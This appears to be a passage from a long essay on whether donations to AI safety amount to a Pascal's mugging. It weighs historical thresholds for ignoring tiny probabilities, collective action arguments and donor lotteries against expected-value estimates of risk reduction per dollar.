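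Nobody should find that convincing, because although hell is likely, handing over the wallet has almost no chance of preventing it. Similarly, a grant that lowers existential risk from 50% to 49.99999% has the same 1 in 10 million chance of making the difference as one that lowers it from 1% to 0.99999%. A higher baseline can make a grant more effective, because many models assume that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the risk, but the effect of any particular grant may still be minute.

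One commenter defended the usual reply, that the risk from AI is high, by saying that it mostly answers a question about what society should do. Someone might accept that governments could greatly reduce the risk but suspect that doing so would mean falling for a mugging, and pointing out that the risk is high addresses that suspicion. Thornley accepted this, and thought it fairly safe to assume that if the risk is high, the world or the US government could avert it. But he had mostly heard the reply given to individuals worried about their own careers, and the assumption that one of them could avert the risk is very doubtful. Brennan's argument applies to both governments and individuals, since it calls for strict regulation and also says that people who expect AI to cause extinction soon should get a job trying to stop it.

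Thornley doesn't think AI safety is a Pascal's mugging for individuals either. He argued that the outcome is still open and that his readers are at most about four connections away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. If each person in a chain of four has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading the next, the message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, that falls to 1 in 100 million. The person at the end must then act on the message, and the action must prevent a catastrophe. Another commenter added that work with a small chance of preventing a catastrophe also has a small chance of causing one, and Thornley agreed that donors should count both.

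### Size

The simplest test is whether the chance of making the difference is above some minimum. In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities, but he left open how small they had to be.

In a 1777 essay, the French naturalist Buffon argued that people should treat any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated the essay in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. Buffon reasoned that people fear death more than anything else, yet a healthy 56-year-old man doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours, although the mortality tables of the time put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1. He would also bet at even odds that a man who bought one ticket a day in a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks would die before he won.

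Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, wrote to Buffon that a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would be better, because the mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. The philosopher Petra Kosonen describes two other proposals in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody would worry about that difference. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) also argues for treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. His threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing fifty tails in a row, though he thinks reasonable people can choose different ones.

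In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), Gregory Lewis argued that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is at least 1 in a million. He thought 1 in 10 billion was "reasonably pascalian" but didn't say exactly where between the two the line should fall.

The table shows the smallest gift that reaches each of these probabilities, if the effect is proportional to the money:

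| Source | Probability | Gift needed at 1 basis point per billion dollars | Gift needed at 10 basis points per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon's threshold | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Daniel Bernoulli's threshold | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Condorcet's threshold | 1 in 144,768 | $69 million | $6.9 million |
| Lewis's safe level | 1 in a million | $10 million | $1 million |
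| Lewis's example of a Pascalian probability | 1 in 10 billion | $1,000 | $100 |
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Half a cent | A twentieth of a cent |

The chance that a $1,000 gift prevents an existential catastrophe is below every threshold except Monton's, and at the lower rate it is exactly the probability that Lewis considered Pascalian. The chance for a $1 million grant is below the three eighteenth-century thresholds and reaches Lewis's safe level only at the higher rate. The chance for a $1 billion programme exceeds nearly all the thresholds, though at the lower rate it only just reaches Buffon's. If the field has already spent $3 billion and returns diminish logarithmically, the programme's chance falls to about 1 in 11,600, which is below Buffon's threshold.

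Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times as high as Monton's, so the choice of threshold matters more here than any dispute about the effect of AI safety spending. Buffon's seems too high. The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, agreed with Buffon that people ignore their chance of dying that day, but blamed thoughtlessness. He asked whether anyone would feel perfectly at ease holding one of the ten thousand tickets in a public lottery to choose someone to die immediately.

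One of Buffon's own examples makes his threshold a poor guide for donors. Someone who receives a large deposit from a friend will write a note about it the same day, apparently as a precaution against sudden death. Buffon answered that the note is for the friend's peace of mind, and that people often do more for others than for themselves. Philanthropists also act for others, so a man's calm about his own small risks is weak evidence of which risks they should ignore.

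Lewis argues from the precautions people take against unlikely dangers. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Pilots still practise for it in simulators and plan for it before every take-off, although skipping one briefing would add only a fraction of that risk. Astronomers look for asteroids that could devastate the planet, although Lewis puts the chance of such a collision at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. Few people think either precaution is a case of Pascal's mugging. Lewis accepts that some precautions may not be worthwhile, but he thinks we should judge them by comparing costs and benefits, which a rule of ignoring small probabilities would prevent.

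Many of these precautions guard against repeated risks. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* raises this objection to a similar argument about seatbelts. Drivers wear them because the risk over a lifetime is about 1 in 100, so the habit doesn't show that people should make large sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds. Lewis, who noticed the same problem, estimated that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Doing so once a day for 60 years would raise the chance to about 16%. Fastening a seatbelt or looking both ways also takes almost no effort, whereas an AI safety career or a $1 million grant is a large commitment.

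The search for asteroids is a better comparison, because it is expensive and guards against a danger that is very unlikely to arise in any given century. It supports Lewis's claim that a one-in-a-million chance can be worth paying for, and it suggests that somewhat smaller chances may be too.

### The price of a threshold, and of having none

A threshold also needs a rule for what counts as a single possibility. The simplest version, which Kosonen calls "naive discounting", ignores every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century, spread evenly over time. The chance that it happens in any given hour is about 1 in 9 million. Someone with a threshold of 1 in a million could therefore ignore the risk in every hour, and so ignore the entire 10% risk.

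Another version, tail discounting, ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes. It probably wouldn't ignore extinction, since the future could be better than extinction or, with enough suffering, worse. But people who follow this rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

The version that could undermine the case for AI safety grants is "state discounting", under which a donor should ignore the state of the world in which a grant would make the difference if that state is improbable enough. Kosonen considers this a better objection than the claim that existential risks themselves are too small to matter. But state discounting has problems too. Some forms of it lead to circular preferences, and others to preferring an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse.

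Any sharp threshold also treats nearly identical grants very differently. If we ignore probabilities below 1 in a million, and AI safety spending reduces existential risk by 10 basis points per billion dollars, a $1 million grant counts in full but a $990,000 grant counts for nothing. No estimate of AI safety's effect is nearly precise enough to justify that difference.

Having no threshold leads to a different problem. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives an example in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than 1 chance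 in 10²¹ of working.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** The theory prefers a tiny enough chance of a vast enough prize to any certain good, so it recommends taking all the trades.
- **Timidity.** At some point, the theory allows someone to refuse a slightly lower chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes.
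- **Non-transitivity.** The theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Rules that ignore probabilities below a threshold are timid. Someone who used Buffon's threshold would refuse the 9,206th trade, while someone who used Monton's would go on until about the 35,200th. Timid theories can also make the best choice depend on events in remote parts of the universe that nobody can affect. Expected value theory is reckless if it puts no limit on how good an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories also rank the tiniest chance of an infinite reward above any finite reward that is certain, which leads back to Pascal's wager.

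A donor can accept some timidity and still fund AI safety. A 1 in 10 million chance is a billion times as high as the chance Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger, so a threshold between the two would rule out paying the mugger but allow the $1 million grant. If that threshold were below 1 in 10 billion, it would also allow the $1,000 gift.

### Stakes

Bostrom's mugger needs an enormous reward to make his offer attractive. If the 8.2 billion people alive today have an average of 40 years left, they have about 120 trillion days of life between them. If the mugger could offer no more than that, and had a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering it, Pascal's expected gain would be about 17 minutes of life. His wallet is worth a day of life to him, so he would keep it.

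The case for AI safety doesn't usually need such enormous stakes. If donors count only people alive today, AI safety saves as many lives per dollar as GiveWell's charities at about 0.24 basis points per billion dollars. At 1 basis point per billion, it saves about four times as many:

| Size of gift | Expected present lives saved through AI safety | Lives saved through GiveWell's charities | Lowest chance of preventing extinction that matches them |
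|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 in 41 billion |
| $1 million | 820 | 200 | 1 in 41 million |
| $1 billion | 820,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 41,000 |

Either all three gifts pass this test or none do, because the benefit shrinks in proportion to the cost, apart from a modest effect of diminishing returns on the largest gift. The $1,000 gift's expected benefit per dollar is no worse than the others', so a donor who rejects it must object to the small probability itself.

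Some estimates are below the break-even point. The lowest figure for Rethink Priorities' large project is about 0.2 basis points per billion dollars, so the case for funding it would depend partly on the value of future generations. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, examined how much such a case must depend on them. In her example, a donor could save about 2.5 lives by spending $10,000 on malaria nets. She supposes that AI has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove a hundredth of that risk, or 0.1 basis points. The donor's $10,000 would then have a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

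The donation saves more than 2.5 future lives on average only if the expected future population exceeds 25 billion, counting only people who live more than a century from now. With 11 billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years, reaching that total takes 182 years. Kosonen calculates that humanity can expect to last long enough if the extinction risk is constant at up to 0.38% a year. Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 existential risk this century works out at about 0.18% a year. So even on her cautious figures, the argument doesn't depend on space colonies or digital minds.

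Some arguments for AI safety do depend on very small probabilities. One reader told Brennan that people who call AI safety Pascalian often mean the small probability that the future will contain septillions of people. A high risk of extinction makes a future that large even less likely. This is a good objection to the claim that the slightest reduction in existential risk outweighs every other cause, but it doesn't apply to a donor who is thinking of the 8.2 billion people already alive.

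Relying on a vast future also makes it hard to say when to stop spending. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley point out that one prominent argument from future generations would justify reducing existential risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on it. An argument from present lives limits spending, because if reducing the risk becomes expensive enough, the same money would save more people if spent on malaria nets.

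### Evidence

A tiny probability can still rest on good evidence, and one reader of Lewis's post suggested that this separates ordinary long shots from Pascalian ones. In a large enough election, well-understood models might give a voter only a 1 in a billion chance of deciding the result, which would affect about a billion people. Decades of observations might similarly justify giving a new asteroid search a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction. Bostrom's Pascal has no comparable evidence for his 1 in 10 quadrillion, which he made up during the conversation, so it could be wrong by many factors of ten.

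By this standard, AI safety is in a much weaker position than voting. Another reader said that flights, elections and asteroids have track records, but that nobody has good bounds on the chance that one more year of AI safety research prevents a catastrophe. A rough estimate might multiply five quantities, each easily wrong by a factor of ten. The result could easily be wrong by a factor of about 170 if the errors are independent, and could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 if they are all in the same direction.

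Errors this large also make the most attractive projects look better than they are. Brennan mentions this problem, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Suppose a donor compares ten equally good projects using estimates that are typically wrong by a factor of ten. The highest estimate will usually be around 35 times too high, and the donor will choose that project because of the error.

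Lewis proposes reducing a doubtful estimate, perhaps by several factors of ten, and then taking the reduced figure at face value. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* goes further and argues that it can be reasonable to round a very small probability down to zero when the available evidence is too coarse to distinguish it from other very small probabilities.

That argument counts against large programmes as well as small gifts. The figure of a 1 in 10 billion reduction in existential risk per $1,000 comes from estimating the effect of a much larger sum and dividing. It is therefore about as reliable as the larger estimate, provided that small sums buy proportionate effects. But the effect of the larger sum is also far too small to detect in forecasts of the total risk. A $1 billion programme might reduce that risk by 1 to 10 basis points, while the median forecasts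 of different groups range from 0.38% to 25%, a gap of nearly 2,500 basis points.

Still, people can know that something helps without knowing the total risk. Drivers have good reason to wear seatbelts even if they don't know the exact chance of a crash. The case for AI safety work similarly depends on evidence about whether it changes the risk, and in which direction.

One of Lewis's readers proposed dismissing an argument as a mugging if the same reasoning supports an action and its opposite equally well. For every mugger who promises to reward payment, there could be an unseen one who will reward refusal. The reader also imagined a world in which human-level AI has only a 1 in a trillion chance of arriving within 200 years. In that world, nobody could tell whether research done now would eventually help or do harm, so the size of the stakes would be no reason to fund it.

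Researchers can now test their work on AI systems that companies already sell. FAR.AI's tests of Gemini led Google to change the model, which is evidence that safety research can improve an AI system. Critics who think such research speeds up AI development could still argue that the field's overall effect is harmful.

A fair comparison of an AI grant with other options also has to count the long-term effects of those options. One of Kokotajlo's readers pointed out that a child saved from malaria could grow up to cause or prevent an extinction. Counting such effects for both donations makes it much harder to conclude that one is astronomically better.

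Kokotajlo concluded that projects to reduce existential risk "shelter within the herd of ordinary behaviors". He found it difficult to think of a rule for tiny probabilities that would rule out these projects without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He thought it naive to put existential risk ahead of everything else even if the chance of preventing extinction were 1 in a quadrillion, and equally naive to say that people who work on it have fallen for Pascal's mugging.

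The comparison with ordinary behaviour is a good defence against objections based only on how small the probabilities are. It defends the evidence for those probabilities less convincingly, because road safety researchers and election forecasters can check their predictions against what happens, whereas AI safety donors can check only the early steps, such as whether a team finishes its research and whether a company uses it.

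Donors who give more can check more of what their money did. A $1,000 donor will learn almost nothing about it and has to rely on the record of the fund or charity that received the gift. A $1 million donor can find out whether a team produced something useful, but must still guess how that affects the risk. The managers of a $1 billion programme can try several approaches, see which ones AI companies and governments adopt, and stop paying for the rest. None of them will have the kind of track record that supports an estimate about voting, so a donor who insists on one should reject all three gifts, while a donor who asks only for a plausible way the work could help, and some reason to expect more good than harm, can accept any of them.

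## Whether to judge the single grant or the cause

At 1 basis point of risk reduction per billion dollars, a $1 million grant has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, and a thousand such grants together have a 1 in 10,000 chance. A donor who ignores chances below 1 in a million would reject each grant but approve a single programme made up of all thousand.

The same problem arises with real grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants before it closed, averaging about $43,000. At 1 basis point of risk reduction per billion dollars, the average grant had about a 1 in 230 million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, and all the grants together had about a 1 in 290,000 chance. Under a rule that ignores chances below 1 in a million, the fund was worth running even though none of its grants was worth making.

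### Many small chances

Robert Wiblin, who later hosted the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected to such thresholds in 2012. In *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, he estimated that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. He guessed that a talented person's chance of averting a global catastrophe over a career is only ten to a hundred times lower. Wiblin had never heard anyone rule out campaigning just because it combines low odds with high stakes, though people may doubt that it is worth the effort. He saw no point between the two cases at which to stop trusting expected value.

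He then imagined one person considering a project with a tiny chance of a giant payoff, and a group of 100 people considering the same project with about 100 times the chance. Wiblin found it weird that, if the threshold lies between those two chances, the individual should refuse and the group should go ahead.

A reader made a related argument in reply to Thornley's *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), in which a stranger offers an almost non-existent chance of saving everyone from hell in exchange for your wallet. The reader supposed instead that you could take a huge number of such actions, which together would be certain to save everyone. If you refused each action because its chance was too small, you would refuse them all, and everyone would go to hell. The reader thought the same applied to AI safety, because thousands of altruists would rather live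 in a world where they all work to reduce the risk. If 10,000 people each remove one microdoom, together they remove one percentage point of risk.

To support a donation to AI safety, these arguments need three premises:

1. Many small contributions add up to a large one.
2. Enough other people will contribute.
3. A donor may count what other people do when judging their own gift.

### Whether the chances add up

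Small chances add up only if they are sufficiently independent, as Kosonen shows in her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), using a case like this one. Suppose a vast number of people each pay Bostrom's mugger. If he is honest, they all get their reward, but more payments don't make him more likely to be honest, so the chance that anyone gets anything stays at 1 in 10 quadrillion.

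AI safety grants are somewhere in between. Some are separate attempts, so one can succeed where another fails. But they also depend on some of the same uncertain conditions, such as whether AI companies would act on any charity's research. If there is only a 5% chance that such research can affect the outcome, all the research grants together have at most a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

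That ceiling is a good way to tell AI safety from a Pascal's mugging. In a comment on *Pascal's Wager is defined by low probabilities not by large payoffs*, Yudkowsky argued that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each added dollar contributes only a tiny share of the chance of success. He thought the comparison with Pascal's wager would be fair only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability. Paying the mugger fits that description because it does good only if he is honest, which is very unlikely. AI safety would fit it only if the work were almost certainly useless.

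Passing doesn't make success likely, though. One of Kokotajlo's readers proposed judging a small chance by what would happen if humanity spent everything it was likely to spend on the problem. The reader supposed that this was $70 billion over 20 years, enough for ten million grants of $7,000:

| Chance that each $7,000 grant makes the difference | Sum over ten million grants | The reader's view |
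|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Near certainty, if no two grants overlap | A good use of money |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | Still good, if these are the best chances available |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | Much more sceptical |

At 1 basis point per billion dollars, a $7,000 grant has a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and $70 billion has a 0.7% chance. If returns diminish from the $3 billion already spent, the chance for $70 billion falls to about 1 in 1,000. Either figure is far above the level that worried the reader. But Kokotajlo, in his answer, wondered whether the underlying principle might be to follow a policy if it will probably work. AI safety fails that standard, because the money will probably make no difference even if every donor joins in.

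The example of the stranger and the many actions is therefore much more favourable than the real case, because the actions together are certain to save the stranger, while all AI safety philanthropy combined has about a 1% chance of success, or much less, on the more cautious estimates. Someone who wants a good chance of success, rather than just a non-negligible one, has to believe one of the more optimistic estimates.

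### Whether other people's gifts count

The assumption that other people will contribute is easy to defend, since philanthropists now give roughly $1.5 billion a year to AI safety, more than enough to fund a thousand $1 million grants. It is less clear why other people's contributions should affect what one donor does.

Kosonen examines the question with an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped. Many defence systems could fire at it, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of stopping it. They will probably succeed if they all fire, but if every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. Philosophers call this an each-we dilemma, because each person does what their theory recommends, yet together they do worse by that same theory.

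The usual reply to people who think their vote is pointless is that a small chance of affecting millions of people can be worth a lot. Someone who treats small chances as zero can't give that reply. Kosonen argues that to avoid the dilemma, they must accept what she calls collective difference-making, which means asking whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making the difference. They could do this by lowering their threshold until such dilemmas no longer arise, or by pooling everyone's choices and applying the threshold to the total.

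She discusses several possible justifications:

- **Group reasons.** If a group ought to do something, its members may each have a reason to do their part.
- **Helping without being decisive.** The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result doesn't depend on it, as long as it is still open whether enough people will act. Kosonen isn't sure Nefsky would apply this to the asteroid, where each shot could succeed regardless of the others.
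- **Good rules.** Rule consequentialists follow the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them, and a rule of firing at asteroids would do better than a rule of leaving it to others.
- **Evidence about similar people.** On evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. If other donors think as you do, your decision to give is evidence that they will give too.

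A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Kosonen's argument, objected that someone who cares only about people's welfare should compare the options they have. A donor who can't control what others do can't choose "everyone gives", so its probability of success is irrelevant to their choice. The commenter accepted that rule consequentialism and evidential decision theory might avoid the objection, but most donors who calculate expected value hold neither view.

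Pooling also gives strange results. Suppose there are a million defence systems, each with a 3 in a million chance of hitting the asteroid, and everyone ignores chances below Daniel Bernoulli's threshold of 1 in 100,000. If all of them fire, they have a 95% chance of success, so under the pooled rule they should fire. But with everyone else firing, any one shot has only about a 1 in 7 million chance of being needed. If only one system exists, its shot has a 1 in 330,000 chance of saving the world, 20 times as high, yet under the same rule it shouldn't fire. The first AI safety donors were in a similar position. Their money may have done more per dollar than anyone's since, but they had almost no one to pool it with, unless they could count donors who hadn't started giving.

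Kosonen herself raises the further problem that it isn't obvious who belongs to the group. If it includes only people alive now, we could end up in the same dilemma with future generations. If it includes every agent in the universe, what a donor on Earth should do depends on how many aliens face similar choices, and with enough of them there may be almost no small chances left to ignore. She adds that it is unclear whether the others must only face the same choice or must also choose to act.

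She doesn't need to solve these problems, because her argument is a dilemma. If collective difference-making is plausible, donors can't dismiss AI safety on the grounds that each has too small a chance of making a difference, since the group's chance is large enough. If it is implausible, people who ignore small chances will let the asteroid hit, which makes their theory implausible too.

The first half of Kosonen's argument depends on the numbers. On her deliberately cautious figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. She considers that chance non-negligible, but it is a tenth of Buffon's threshold for negligibility and only just reaches Daniel Bernoulli's. The second half is stronger, because a rule is bad for people trying to protect the Earth if everyone can follow it correctly and still let a preventable asteroid destroy the Earth.

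### What the donor controls

One reason to judge the single grant is that other people's grants will go ahead or not whatever the donor does. Their success is also no reason to add another. The campaign against smallpox saved millions of lives, but another dollar for it today would save nobody. In the same way, if a thousand AI safety grants together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, the first 600 might have funded every competent team, leaving nothing useful for the other 400 to fund. A donor can't tell from the total whether the next grant would do any good.

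*On expected utility, part 1* argues that a common defence of maximizing expected value, that it gives the best results over many repeated gambles, doesn't help someone who will make a choice only once or a few times, such as choosing a career. It argues that appealing to collective action among people with the same values doesn't help either. Its author still favours maximizing expected value, but for other reasons.

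This argument is right about what to measure, but it doesn't support a threshold. If only the gift matters, the donor should estimate what the gift adds and compare it with what the same money would do elsewhere. At 1 basis point of risk reduction per billion dollars, a $1,000 gift saves 0.8 lives in expectation, even if the donor controls nothing else.

Much of the appeal of ignoring such a gift seems to come from wanting to make a difference oneself. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that this desire differs from wanting the world to go well. In one of their examples, two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of the two attempts will succeed. Donors who dislike the risk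 of achieving nothing will both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do some harm, when they could have saved the same number without harm by both choosing the risky one.

Ignoring tiny probabilities leads to very similar trouble, as Greaves and colleagues note, because the tiny probability is the donor's chance of making the difference, not the chance of extinction. A donor who looks only at the state of the world compares, say, a 10% risk of catastrophe with a 9.99999% risk, and neither is tiny. The two donors could also avoid the bad result by caring about the difference they make together. But then it is hard to justify stopping at two people, and if the group includes everyone, its members are back to caring about the state of the world.

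*Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people often thought collective action was worthwhile but individual action was not, even when the expected ratio of costs to benefits was the same. The feeling that $1,000 can't matter may come partly from this mistake.

### What counts as one choice

Anyone who applies a threshold to "the single choice" has to say where one choice ends and the next begins. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100 million, halfway in factors of ten between the chance Gregory Lewis considered safe and the one he considered Pascalian. At 1 basis point per billion dollars:

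| What the donor judges | Money | Chance of making the difference | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gift | $1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | No |
| The same gift every year for 40 years | $40,000 | 1 in 250 million | No |
| A larger gift every year for 40 years | $400,000 | 1 in 25 million | Yes |
| One monthly payment of a two-year, $1 million grant | $41,667 | 1 in 240 million | No |
| The whole of that grant | $1 million | 1 in 10 million | Yes |
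| A fund's grants for one year | $10 million | 1 in a million | Yes |

Paying a grant monthly is a matter of bookkeeping, and it can't change whether the grant is worth making.

Even defenders of thresholds judge some acts together. According to Kosonen, Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together. On this view, the monthly payments count as a group. An engineer who approves a thousand reactor parts, each with a 1 in a million chance of causing a meltdown, also can't ignore them all, because together they carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000. But if two people each give $60,000 over their lives, each has a 1 in 170 million chance, which is below the threshold. If they marry and share a bank account, they have a 1 in 83 million chance together, which is above it.

 

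Gregory Lewis noticed the same difficulty in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. People can divide a safety measure so finely that every part looks negligible, even though they endorse the measure as a whole. He suggested that a chance might not count as Pascalian if it reaches 1 in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it. AI safety passes easily, since $10 million is enough at this rate, but people still have to decide which ways of dividing it are reasonable.

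A donor lottery makes the problem harder to avoid. Donors pay into a pot, and the winner decides which charities receive the whole pot. *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016) proposed the idea as a way for small donors to share the fixed costs of finding good projects. According to *Donor lotteries*, a January 2023 draw had a $2 million pot.

Suppose a $1,000 lottery ticket gives a donor a 0.1% chance of directing $1 million. The winner's grant would have a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, so the ticket has a 1 in 10 billion chance, the same as giving the $1,000 directly. Each step is above the threshold of 1 in 100 million, but their product is below it. Before the draw, a donor who uses that threshold should ignore the chance of preventing a catastrophe and plan to spend any winnings on malaria nets. After winning, the same donor should count that chance and may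 well switch to AI safety, even though nothing about AI safety has changed.

The lottery can still be worth entering because, as EA Funds' *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season* points out, a winner has a reason to research carefully where to give. If that research doubles the effect of the money, the ticket's chance rises to 1 in 5 billion. That gain comes entirely from better grants, not from regrouping the odds.

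In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao extends the idea of judging choices together. He argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value if they considered the whole series of decisions they face. This works best when a life contains many gambles with reasonable odds, because the wins and losses tend to even out. Giving $10,000 a year to AI safety for forty years has a 1 in 25 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, so that donor's wins and losses will not even out.

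### Small donors, foundations and governments

A small donor can judge the cause as a whole to check for a Pascal's mugging, and judge the single gift to decide whether to give. If AI safety as a whole has a fair chance of lowering the risk, a 1 in 10 billion chance from $1,000 only reflects how small the gift is relative to the whole effort. The donor then needs to know what the next $1,000 will add, and whether it would do more good elsewhere. Giving through a large fund may improve the choice of projects, but the donor's share of the result stays as small. Someone who mainly wants to know that their own money helped a person should probably buy malaria nets. Greaves and colleagues suggest that this wish may have more to do with living a meaningful life than with benevolence.

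For a large foundation, requiring each grant to meet a minimum chance of preventing a catastrophe would be self-defeating. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, which at this rate has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If its staff rejected every grant with a chance below 1 in a million, they could make no grant smaller than $10 million. They should judge the odds for the whole portfolio but still ask what it would lose without each grant, because otherwise they will overlook useless grants among the good ones.

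A government can require other people to contribute. A programme costing one per cent of US GDP, about $290 billion, would come to roughly $850 for each American. If lowering the risk by one basis point still cost $1 billion at that scale, each person's share would have about a 1 in 12 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the programme would lower the risk by 2.9 percentage points. With diminishing returns, it would lower the risk by about 14 basis points, or 1 in 700, which is still above Buffon's threshold. Officials would have to show that the programme was worth $290 billion, but no taxpayer could avoid paying on the grounds that their own $850 was unlikely to prevent a catastrophe.
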